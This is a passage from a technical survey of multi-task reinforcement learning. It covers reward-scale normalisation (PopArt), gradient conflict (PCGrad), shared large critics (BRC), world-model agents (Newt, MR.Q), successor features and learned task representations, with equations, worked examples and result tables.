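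4. the reward function stays fixed long enough for the agent to profit from what it learns, and early mistakes are not permanent.

The doors task with a single try fails the last condition. The first condition fails if the agent meets a reward function that was left out of training. Suppose an agent trained on A and B meets C, which rewards only the middle door. It opens the left door, gets nothing, concludes that the reward function must be B, and opens the right door, which also gives nothing. Its belief covers only A and B, so its next action depends on how the network happens to respond to histories it never saw in training. Zintgraf and colleagues expect both the inference and the policy to fail in such cases and suggest further training.

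The same conditions apply to large sequence models. In-context reinforcement learning lets a model with frozen weights adapt by reading its own history. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines this history as past states, actions and rewards. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, also allows many other things in the context, including demonstrations, task descriptions and feedback in ordinary language. But it holds that a prompt is not enough unless it carries evidence that can change the model's later decisions in a way that suits the task.

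The third condition is usually the hardest to meet. In a simulator, the training program computes the reward from exact positions and forces, which a real robot may have no sensors to measure. Monitored MDPs model this situation by letting something outside the agent determine whether the agent observes its reward. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves the room. The task stays the same, but the agent can no longer learn anything new about it.

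That paper has an example, much like the doors, of a reward the agent can never observe. One path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which. Under the paper's method, the agent assumes the worst about the third path and takes the gold. With the same caution, an agent at the doors chooses the middle one.

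If a designer has installed the program that scores a robot's behaviour, the designer already knows the reward function and could describe it to the policy directly, which would save the robot from exploring to infer it. Inference from rewards is most useful when the score comes from outside and nobody can write down the rule behind it, as with a customer's ratings or a visitor's clicks. Pretrained families of policies also depend on observed rewards when they infer a task online. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), those rewards are the agent's only source of information about what it should do.

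## Network designs for learning many tasks at once

If the designer knows the reward function and describes it to the policy, the mean-reward theorem no longer limits the reward the policy can get. But one network still has to learn all the tasks, and it often does worse than separate networks would. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, note that several methods avoid this problem by training a separate agent for each task and then training one network to copy them all. These methods produce a single policy but need as much experience as training the agents separately.

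### Rewards of different sizes

A value network usually learns by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the return. Suppose one game has returns of about 1,000 and another has returns of about 1, and the network's predictions are 10% too low in both. The errors are about 100 and 0.1. The gradient is proportional to the error, so the first game affects the shared weights about a thousand times as strongly, even though the percentage error is the same. The policy's updates also grow with the size of the returns.

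A common remedy for differences in reward scale between tasks is to clip every reward to a small fixed range. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that this changes the task. If no reward is negative, the agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. Clipping also leaves some of the imbalance in place, because a game that gives a reward at every step still has larger returns than one that gives a reward once a minute. The returns also grow as the agent improves, so the designer can't choose the right scale in advance.

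PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns in each task $i$. The network has a separate value output for each task, which predicts the normalised return $n_i$. The unnormalised value estimate is $\sigma_i n_i + \mu_i$. All updates use normalised errors, so each task has a similar influence on the shared weights.

One complication is that every value estimate would jump whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changed, although the network had learned nothing. PopArt cancels the jump by adjusting the weights $w$ and offset $b$ of the output layer:

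$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

For example, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a normalised prediction of 2 stands for a value of 70. If the mean and standard deviation become 60 and 20, the adjustment changes the normalised prediction to 0.5, which still stands for 70.

Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA, an existing agent, and trained a single policy on 57 Atari video games. The table gives the median score over the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

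| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The games were the same, so reward size alone caused the drop from 59.7% to 0.3%. The policy didn't receive the name of the game, but the screen shows which game it is. Only the value outputs were specific to a game, and the agent doesn't need them after training.

### Gradients that conflict

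Yu and colleagues define the gradients of two tasks as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes its cosine negative.

This happens at the three doors even when the policy receives the letter A or B. Suppose the policy scores each door by adding a shared weight to a weight specific to the current letter, and initially chooses all three doors equally often. The first update for A raises the left door's score and lowers the right door's, and the first update for B does the reverse. The letter-specific weights are separate, so the two updates don't interfere there. In the shared weights they nearly cancel (their cosine is −0.97), leaving a small push towards the middle door. The shared weights therefore train on the mean reward, as a policy that doesn't receive the letter would.

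This policy still learns the right answer, because the letter-specific weights are enough to produce it. Yu and colleagues agree that conflict between gradients isn't harmful in itself, because their sum still gives the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. In their account, conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply.

Their method, PCGrad, changes the gradients before adding them up. If task A's gradient conflicts with task B's, PCGrad removes the part of it that points against B's:

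$$\mathbf{g}_A' = \mathbf{g}_A - \frac{\mathbf{g}_A \cdot \mathbf{g}_B}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_B \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}_B,$$

and it does the same for $\mathbf{g}_B$ using the original $\mathbf{g}_A$. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

If a network has two weights and the task gradients are $\mathbf{g}_A = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g}_B = (-4, 4)$, the gradients conflict because their dot product is −4. PCGrad changes $\mathbf{g}_A$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $\mathbf{g}_B$ to $(0, 4)$. The table shows the approximate change in each task's loss after one step of size 0.01 against the combined gradient.

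| | Combined gradient | Task A's loss | Task B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−3, 4) | +0.030 | −0.280 | −0.250 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 4.5) | −0.005 | −0.160 | −0.165 |

With the plain sum, task B's larger gradient makes task A worse. PCGrad improves both tasks, but for very small steps it lowers the total loss more slowly.

PCGrad can do better than a plain gradient step when the steps are larger. If the loss surface curves sharply, a big step improves the dominant task by less than its slope predicts and harms the other task by more. Yu and colleagues prove that for two tasks, one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than a plain step if the conflict, the curvature and the step size are all large enough. The step must be at least $2/L$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and plain gradient descent is guaranteed to make progress only below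 that size. So the theorem covers only cases where a plain step might not reduce the loss. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help with smaller steps.

In the original experiments, PCGrad improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad doesn't minimise any clear objective, so it is hard to say in general where it will end up. The paper also notes that PCGrad works well only if it goes through the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient isn't always right. PCGrad also has to compute a separate gradient for every task in the batch, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of tasks.

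### Separate weights for separate tasks

Tasks can't interfere with each other through weights they don't share. The simplest way to separate some of the weights is to give each task its own output layer, called a head, on top of a shared network. PopArt's value outputs are an example. *Not All Tasks Are Equally Difficult* (2023) describes this design as fixed routing, because training never changes which task each head serves.

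*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020) describes a policy network that learns what to share between tasks. The network has several layers, each with a few modules. A second network, the router, takes the state and the task's index and sets how strongly each module feeds into each module of the next layer. Similar tasks can then use mostly the same modules. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this design reached a 60% success rate on the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, a standard benchmark.

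In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how well many tasks can share one network by training Prompt-DT on up to 160 simulated control tasks. Prompt-DT is a transformer that learns from recorded data, using a short example trajectory to identify the task before predicting the next action. Its normalised scores fell as the number of tasks grew.

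| Size of Prompt-DT | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 million parameters | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| 173.3 million parameters | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |

On 160 tasks, the network with 118 times as many parameters scored about ten points higher than the small network, but still well below the small network's score on 10 tasks. Enlarging the network beyond 20 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement. The gradients of individual tasks agreed less with the overall gradient as the number of tasks rose, with most of the drop between 10 and 40 tasks.

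Kong and colleagues therefore added separate modules called experts. They first trained the shared network on all the tasks, then trained each expert on its own small group of tasks, and finally trained a router to combine the experts. This beat every baseline at all three scales. When they instead trained the experts, router and shared network together from the start, without giving each expert its own small group of tasks, the gain was marginal and the conflicts inside the experts were even worse.

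Separate weights are also useful when the tasks look very different. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Mixture-of-World Models* that telling a shared model which task it faces is often not enough without a lot of expert data. They train one agent on 26 Atari games, with image encoders that serve clusters of games and a set of transformers that predict what happens next. Its average score was 110.4% of human level, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate models with twice as many parameters in total.

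### BRC: share everything and enlarge the critic

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach with BRC, which shares one set of network weights across all tasks and relies on a much larger network to keep the tasks from interfering with each other. Three of the paper's five authors later wrote the RCRL paper.

Like many reinforcement-learning agents, BRC has an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ that the actor is trained to maximise. BRC changes the critic in three ways.

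**Size and normalisation.** An ordinary critic performs worse as it grows, even when it trains on many tasks. BRC's critic uses residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, and normalisation layers, which keep internal signals at a steady size. With this design, adding parameters improves performance.

**A cross-entropy loss.** Instead of predicting one number, the critic divides the range of possible returns into bins and gives a probability $p_k$ for each. Its value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities. Training compares them with target probabilities $q_k$:

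$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_k} = p_k - q_k,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the network's raw output for bin $k$. The derivative always lies between −1 and 1, so a task with huge returns can't produce a huge error signal at the output, as it can with a squared error. Because the bins cover a fixed range, BRC also divides each task's rewards by the highest return that the agent has reached in that task so far.

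**Learned task embeddings.** Each task has a list of numbers $e_i$, which the network receives as an extra input and adjusts during training. The alternative is a separate head for each task, and the two designs differ in what the tasks share:

$$Q_i(s,a) = w_i^{\top}\phi(s,a) \quad\text{(heads)}, \qquad Q_i(s,a) = f(s,a,e_i) \quad\text{(embeddings)}.$$

When each task has its own output head, all tasks share the same features $\phi$ and can only weight them differently, so $\phi$ must contain whatever any task needs. Task embeddings let the features change from task to task. The embeddings of tasks with similar robot bodies ended up close together during training.

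On nine humanoid tasks, embeddings outperformed heads at every network size, and heads outperformed separate single-task agents only above a certain size. In the RCRL experiments, however, heads and embeddings performed about equally well, so the advantage of embeddings may depend on the set-up.

Nauman and colleagues tested BRC on 283 tasks from five benchmarks, including Atari games, Meta-World and a simulated robot hand. They divided the tasks into groups and trained a separate agent on each group. The largest group had 85 tasks, each with a different object for the hand to manipulate. With the same settings for every group, the multi-task agents did at least as well as the single-task ones. On 20 hard humanoid tasks, BRC needed half as much experience and a fortieth as many gradient updates as the best single-task agents.

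Single-task critics stopped improving with size at around 64 million parameters, while multi-task critics were still improving beyond 250 million. The largest multi-task network had a billion parameters and trained on 80 tasks with 12 different robot bodies. It needed 64,000 transitions to match the final score of TD-MPC2, an earlier agent that had learned from almost a hundred times as much recorded data.

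Gradient conflicts became less frequent as the networks grew. Nauman and colleagues suggest that a large enough network may not need methods like PCGrad, and BRC outperformed PCGrad in their tests. One possible reason, based on the three-door example, is that when a network has enough weights that respond to the task, different tasks don't have to change the same ones.

To find out which of the three changes mattered most, they trained agents with every combination of them on the nine humanoid tasks. They then calculated each change's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be added. The scaled critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. That figure includes both the new architecture and the larger size, whose effects can't really be separated because ordinary critics got worse as they grew. Removing any of the three changes lowered the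 score.

It is unclear why BRC keeps improving with size while Prompt-DT stalls at 20 million parameters. They have different architectures and losses, and Prompt-DT predicts actions while BRC's large network predicts values. Unlike Prompt-DT, BRC also collects its own experience while it trains. When Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on recorded data from the 80 tasks, it fell slightly short of TD-MPC2. The online version did nearly 20% better than the version trained on recorded data, so the source of the data is plausibly part of the explanation.

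### Planning or representations?

Newt, the language-instructed agent from the opening section, builds on TD-MPC2. Hansen and colleagues trained it on their own benchmark, MMBench, which has 200 tasks in ten groups. These include 85 robot-arm and other robotics tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill3, 27 Atari games and 19 new arcade-style tasks. Each task comes with an instruction and 10 to 40 demonstrations. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) extended MMBench to 210 tasks and added 427 hours of video with recorded actions and rewards.

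Newt's world model predicts how a compressed version of the state will change and what reward will follow. Newt chooses its actions by planning. At each step it considers several possible action sequences, uses the model to predict where they would lead, and scores each sequence by

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H}\,\hat r_H + \gamma^{H+1}\,\hat V,$$

the predicted rewards over a short horizon $H$ plus the predicted value of the state at the end. The instruction is an input to every part of the model. Newt trains on the demonstrations before it starts to act, and it continues to use them afterwards. Like BRC, it uses a cross-entropy loss for values, because squared errors work badly when rewards differ so much between tasks.

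After 100 million steps over all 200 tasks, Newt scored higher than PPO and FastTD3, two strong agents without world models. But on Atari and two other task groups, it often did no better than a policy that only copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these groups are too different from one another for learning them together to help. Newt's world model did learn some of the dynamics, though. On most of eight test tasks, Newt could plan up to 48 steps ahead, carry out the plan without further observations, and still score close to its normal performance.

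Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that planning isn't what makes such agents work. Their agent, MR.Q, also trains a network to predict the next compressed state and the reward, but it never plans with those predictions. They serve only to shape the features that the actor and critic use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{predictive}},$$

where the first term is the critic's usual loss. The reasoning is that rewards alone give a weak and shifting training signal, while every transition tells the network something about what happens next.

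After 10 million steps, a tenth of Newt's original budget, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks and took less computing time. When each method trained one agent on all 200 tasks, MR.Q scored higher early on (0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps), but both finished with similar scores.

A baseline with no encoder feeds the raw state and the instruction straight into TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. It also matched or beat Newt on the four groups where it was tested. This is good evidence that planning isn't necessary with this amount of experience. But MR.Q's lead over Newt isn't evidence for predictive features, because this baseline lacks them and still did at least as well as Newt.

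The better evidence for predictive features is that MR.Q beat the baseline in three of the four groups of tasks and matched it in the other. Its features were also more varied. On one group, it took 89 dimensions to describe 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features and 21 for the baseline's, and the baseline's critic had many more inactive units. In a separate test, adding the predictive loss to PPO helped at all four network sizes, whereas enlarging the network without that loss helped little.

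Planning may still help with ten times as much experience, which is the setting Newt was designed for. BRC, Newt and MR.Q all give a single large network a description of the task, and all three need something besides rewards and a squared error to make the extra size useful.

### New tasks

The scores so far are for tasks the networks trained on. A user with a new reward function needs to know how the same network performs on it.

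After training BRC on the 85 objects, Nauman and colleagues tested the robot hand on 29 new ones without changing any weights. For each new object, they used 300 transitions to find the best existing task embedding, and the hand then succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a randomly chosen embedding did reasonably well.

This result is impressive, but the objects differed in shape, which affects the physics and not the hand's goal. Training on 85 shapes resembles domain randomization, and the good results with random embeddings suggest that the policy had become robust to shape. The experiment doesn't show that choosing among old embeddings would work for a new reward function, and that approach can't work if the new function calls for behaviour that none of them produces.

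Starting from BRC's weights made training on 15 new tasks faster than starting from scratch and gave better final performance. It was also better than giving a fresh network all the experience that BRC had trained on. Transfer to three new humanoid tasks improved with the number of humanoid tasks used for pretraining (three, six or nine) and with the size of the network.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a similar test with MR.Q and Newt on 28 unseen tasks, starting from agents trained for 10 million steps.

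| Further training per task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q did better than the other agent on 17 of the 28 tasks. The difference between the two agents is much smaller than either agent's gain from training. Without further training, neither performed well on the new tasks.

Shen and colleagues adapted a 70-task model to ten new tasks, using the agent's random exploration to choose two existing embeddings as a starting point. One was the embedding that best predicted how the state changes, and the other was the one that best predicted the rewards and values. After training, this gave an average score of 73.4 on the new tasks, compared with 70.6 when they chose by dynamics alone and 65.8 when they chose by rewards and values alone. These differences are about the size of the variation between the three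 training runs, so the ranking is tentative.

The embeddings it picked can be rough matches for the task. For a walker that had to run forwards, the closest match by reward was running backwards, probably because a walker that explores randomly near its starting point earns similar rewards under both tasks. That may be fine as a starting point for more training, since the agent has learned to move its legs quickly, but without that training the walker would run in the wrong direction.

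Retaining performance on old tasks while learning new ones is a separate problem. Replaying stored experience from the old tasks let the agent learn the new ones but preserved only 42% of its original performance. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks preserved 86% but left the agent with little ability to learn. Shen and colleagues' method preserved 93.5%. It penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights, which leaves the weights freer to change.

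How the designer describes the task limits which new tasks these agents can handle. A task index is useless for a new task, and a learned embedding can represent a new reward function only after someone has observed some of its rewards and used them to choose or adjust the embedding. Of the three, only a written instruction can describe a new task before the agent has any experience of it.

Newt's instructions don't yet achieve this reliably, as its failures with unfamiliar object names showed. Hansen and colleagues call language understanding a bottleneck and point out that Newt saw one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks. A frozen language model turns each instruction into a list of 512 numbers. Two hundred points can't span a space with 512 dimensions, so the network has very little basis for handling new instructions. Hansen and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions during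 training and pretraining on other data that includes language.

Better language understanding wouldn't supply the parts of the reward function that are missing from an instruction. One of Newt's instructions is "Run as fast as possible using all 4 legs", which leaves out how much to penalise effort and whether falling over matters. Many reward functions fit that instruction, and by Ollivier's result on partial descriptions, the best a policy can do with it is to optimise the mean of those functions.

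## Successor features

A reward-conditioned network has to learn from experience how an action's value changes with the description of the reward. This learning is unnecessary if the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, because a policy's value is then the same weighted sum of the amounts of each quantity it will collect. An agent that has learned those amounts for a policy can calculate the policy's value under a new reward without further experience.

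### From rewards to values

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ has the form

$$r_{\mathbf w}(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf w = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a,s')\, w_i.$$

The features $\phi_i$ are numbers that describe the step, such as whether a robot delivered a cup or how much energy it used. The weights $\mathbf w$ set how much each feature contributes to the reward and act as the task vector. Tasks in this family have the same dynamics and features and differ only in $\mathbf w$.

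Putting this reward into the definition of the expected return gives

$$Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf w}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_0^{\top}\mathbf w + \gamma\,\phi_1^{\top}\mathbf w + \gamma^2\phi_2^{\top}\mathbf w + \cdots \,\Big|\, s,a\right] = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf w,$$

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \cdots \,\Big|\, s,a\right],$$

where $\phi_t$ holds the features of step $t$. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. The remaining factor, $\psi^{\pi}$, contains the policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

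Suppose a policy delivers 2 cups and uses 15 units of energy in expectation. If the reward is 10 per cup, minus 1 per unit of energy, the policy's value is $20 - 15 = 5$. If the energy penalty drops to 0.2 per unit, we can calculate the policy's new value, $20 - 3 = 17$, without running the robot again.

Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

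Any algorithm that learns values can therefore learn $\psi^{\pi}$ by predicting $d$ numbers instead of one and using the features in place of the reward. When a new task arrives, the designer either supplies $\mathbf w$ or estimates it by regression from steps labelled with the new reward.

In 1993, Peter Dayan described the special case with one feature per state and called it the successor representation. Each entry of $\psi^{\pi}$ is then the discounted number of future visits to one state, which is the occupancy measure without its rescaling. Like the occupancy measure, $\psi^{\pi}$ depends on the dynamics, so the stored values become wrong if, for example, the floor becomes slippery. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) addresses this problem.

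### Choosing among stored policies

In the three-door example, each door has one feature, which is 1 if the agent opens that door and 0 otherwise. Reward A then has weights $\mathbf w = (1, 0.6, 0)$ and reward B has weights $(0, 0.6, 1)$. The agent has stored three policies, each of which always opens one door, with successor features $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Under a new reward with weights $(0.2, 0.3, 0.9)$, the three policies have values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, so the agent opens the third door without any training on the new reward.

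When an episode has many steps, the agent can do better than pick one stored policy and stick to it. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) compares the stored policies again at every step and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf w.$$

For example, an agent passes two fruit stalls and takes one kind of fruit at each. The first stall offers three apples or one pear, and the second offers one apple or three pears. One stored policy always takes apples and the other always takes pears. Under a new reward of 1 for each piece of fruit, each policy is worth 4. At the first stall, taking the apples and then following the pear policy is worth $3 + 3 = 6$, which is the highest value available, so the agent takes the apples. At the second stall it takes the pears, earning 6 in total, more than either stored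 policy.

Barreto and colleagues prove that this never backfires if the values are exact. If each stored value estimate is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the new policy can be worse than the best stored one, but in no state by more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This compares the new policy with the old ones, which might all be bad at the new task. A second theorem compares it with the optimal policy. If the stored policies are optimal for the weights $\mathbf w_1, \ldots, \mathbf w_n$, and no feature vector is longer than $\phi_{\max}$, then

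$$Q^{*}_{\mathbf w}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf w}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert \mathbf w - \mathbf w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right).$$

The loss is small if the agent has already solved a similar task, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a distance of 0.1 between the weights allows a loss of 20, while a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. At the doors, the new weights are 0.37 from the nearest stored task, $(0,0,1)$, so the bound allows a loss of 0.75, but the actual loss is zero.

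Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent picks up or avoids three classes of object on its way to a goal. They randomly chose a new reward for each class every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in a row. The agent kept learning during each task, so the test measures how much previous tasks help with new ones, not zero-shot performance. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies without them, which was about twice that of plain Q-learning.

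A simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already given the agent the quantities that the test tasks would reward.

### When no stored policy goes far enough

GPI can miss good behaviour that is two steps away from any policy the agent has stored. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a traveller who likes coffee and food. The traveller can go straight to the best coffee bar, with features $(1,0)$, or to the best restaurant, with features $(0,1)$. Or they can accept a small penalty to research the city, and then also choose among five places that serve both.

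Suppose the stored policies are optimal for coffee alone and for food alone. For a traveller who wants both equally, with weights $(0.71, 0.71)$, the coffee bar and the restaurant are each worth 0.71, while the best mixed place is worth 1 minus the penalty for research. But neither stored policy goes to a mixed place even after the research, so research only lowers the return under either policy, and GPI never chooses it.

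Borsa and colleagues therefore train one network to represent the successor features of many policies. The network takes a vector $\mathbf z$ as an extra input, which stands for the policy that is optimal when the weights are $\mathbf z$:

$$Q^{\pi_{\mathbf z}}_{\mathbf w}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\psi_i(s,a,\mathbf z).$$

These are universal successor features. The vector $\mathbf w$ says which task the agent is scored on and $\mathbf z$ says which policy is being scored. The training target for $\psi(s,a,\mathbf z)$ is

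$$\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',\mathbf z), \qquad a' = \arg\max_b \psi(s',b,\mathbf z)^{\top}\mathbf z.$$

Because $\mathbf w$ does not appear in the target, one stored transition can train the network for every $\mathbf z$, just as relabelling lets one transition be used for many rewards. In the coffee example, the agent trained only on the two pure tasks, but the program also updated the network for five random $\mathbf z$ at a time. The agent came close to optimal on the mixed tasks.

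At test time the agent can apply GPI over any set of vectors $\mathbf z$. If the set contains only the new weights $\mathbf w$, the method becomes a reward-conditioned value function computed as a weighted sum. The distance term in the bound disappears, but the network may be inaccurate at a $\mathbf z$ it has rarely trained on. If the set contains only the training tasks' weights, the estimates are more reliable, but the policies may suit the new task less well.

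Borsa and colleagues compared these options in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. They trained agents on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, and tested them on new mixtures, some with penalties unseen in training. All the agents did well without further training, and those with successor features beat ordinary reward-conditioned value functions. GPI over the four training tasks did better than using the new weights alone. Adding the new weights to those four sometimes made the results worse, especially on tasks with penalties, probably because the network's estimates for those weights were poor. When the researchers drew $\mathbf z$ from a wider region around the training tasks, using the new weights alone did nearly as well as GPI.

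Using the new weights alone requires one query instead of a search. Most later zero-shot methods do this with a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf z)$ that takes the estimated weights as input.

### What a linear reward costs

Any single reward function is linear in some features, since the reward itself can be the only feature ($\phi = r$, with $w = 1$). This choice is trivial, because the successor feature is then just the ordinary value of the policy. Similarly, $n$ reward functions never need more than $n$ features. But a short list of features cannot always express a whole family of reward functions. A world with 1,000 states has 1,000 linearly independent state rewards (1 in one state and 0 elsewhere), so no list of 50 features can express them all.

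Whether a family fits can depend on small choices in the formula. Suppose a robot has to match a commanded speed $c$, and the penalty is the squared error:

$$-(v-c)^2 = -v^2 + 2c\,v - c^2.$$

The reward $-(v-c)^2$, where $v$ is the speed and $c$ is the commanded speed, is a weighted sum of the features $v^2$, $v$ and 1 for every $c$, with weights $(-1, 2c, -c^2)$. Walking robots are usually trained with the reward $\exp(-(v-c)^2/\sigma)$ instead. Both rewards are highest at $v = c$, but no finite set of features can express the second as a weighted sum for every $c$.

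The door example shows what happens when a feature is missing. Suppose the agent can open each door quietly or loudly, the features still record only which door it opened, and a new reward is 1 for opening any door quietly. If half the recorded openings of each door were quiet, the regression returns the weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. All six actions then look equally good, so the agent has no reason to be quiet. If every recorded opening of the left door was quiet and every other opening was loud, the regression returns $(1,0,0)$. The agent then always opens the left door, but still has no preference for opening it quietly. More data of the same kind doesn't help. A fourth feature that marks quiet openings would solve the problem, but the agent would first have to learn the successor features for it.

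Di Ventura and colleagues add this error to the theory. When the reward is not exactly linear, the bound becomes

$$\lVert Q^{*}_{r} - Q^{\pi}_{r}\rVert_{\infty} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert \mathbf w_r - \mathbf w_j\rVert + \lVert r - \phi^{\top}\mathbf w_r\rVert_{\infty} + \epsilon\right),$$

where $\mathbf w_r$ are the fitted weights. The three terms measure how far the nearest solved task is, how much of the reward the features miss, and how wrong the value estimates are.

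Adding features reduces the middle term but can increase the others. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated all three in a grid world with 104 cells, where each feature marked a block of cells. As the blocks became smaller, the features could express every reward, but the universal successor features became harder to learn and a fixed set of stored policies covered the growing space of weights less well. The total error of the different methods stayed about the same.

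### Where the features come from

Most of the features so far were hand-made, which works when the designer knows what future users will want. An agent can also learn features from earlier rewards. In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained a network to predict the rewards of the first 20 tasks and used what it had learned as features for the other 230. The agent performed well sooner with these than with the exact hand-made features, possibly because the learned ones were active almost everywhere, which gave a denser training signal.

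Without any rewards, the features have to come from the way states follow one another. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) looks for features that lead to diverse behaviour. An older approach uses the eigenfunctions of the Laplacian, which is

$$\Delta = I - \gamma P_{\pi_0},$$

where $P_{\pi_0}$ contains the transition probabilities under a reference policy, such as one that explores at random. The chosen eigenfunctions are those of $\Delta + \Delta^{*}$ with the smallest eigenvalues ($\Delta^{*}$ is the same operator for time running backwards). They change as little as possible from one state to the next while still differing across the environment.

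In the 21-cell corridor, with an agent that presses its buttons at random, these features are smooth waves. The first is constant, the second rises from one end to the other, and later ones oscillate faster. A regression on the first five spreads a reward of 1 at the right-hand end over nearby cells, predicting about 0.41 in the last cell and 0.35 in the one before. The agent still goes to the right-hand end. But if every second cell has a reward, the fit is nearly flat, so the agent can't tell the rewarded cells from the others.

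**Temporal distances.** Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, introduce HILP, which places states in a space where the distance between two points is the number of steps an optimal policy needs to get from one to the other:

$$\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert \approx d^{*}(s,g).$$

The method learns the map $\phi$ by training a goal-reaching value function of the form $-\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert$ on recorded data without rewards. It then trains a policy on the reward $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}\mathbf z$ for random directions $\mathbf z$, so the policy learns to travel as far as it can in every direction. The change $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ acts as the feature vector. Regressing a new reward on these features gives its $\mathbf z$. If the task is to reach a goal $g$, $\mathbf z$ is the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$.

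An exact map often doesn't exist. Distances in the space are symmetric, but a one-way door makes the trip back longer than the trip out. An exact map can be impossible even when every trip is as long as its return. Suppose three rooms open off a hall, each one step from the hall and two steps from the other rooms. The hall would have to lie halfway between every pair of rooms, which would put two of the rooms at the same point even though they are two steps apart. Park and colleagues therefore describe the result as the best approximation.

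HILP works well in long mazes. On four datasets of a simulated ant, it scored between 21 and 49 out of 100 for reaching goals, while forward-backward (FB) representations and three sets of successor features scored 0 on all four. Searching for intermediate goals at test time raised HILP's scores to between 51 and 65, though the strict definition of zero-shot excludes this kind of planning.

**Predicting the next state.** Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler method, RLDP, in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*. An encoder turns each state into a feature vector $\phi(s)$, and a second network predicts the next feature vector from the current one and the action. Starting from $h_0 = \phi(s_0)$, RLDP predicts $H$ steps ahead (five in the main tests) by feeding each prediction back into the second network, then compares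 the predictions with the features of the states that actually followed.

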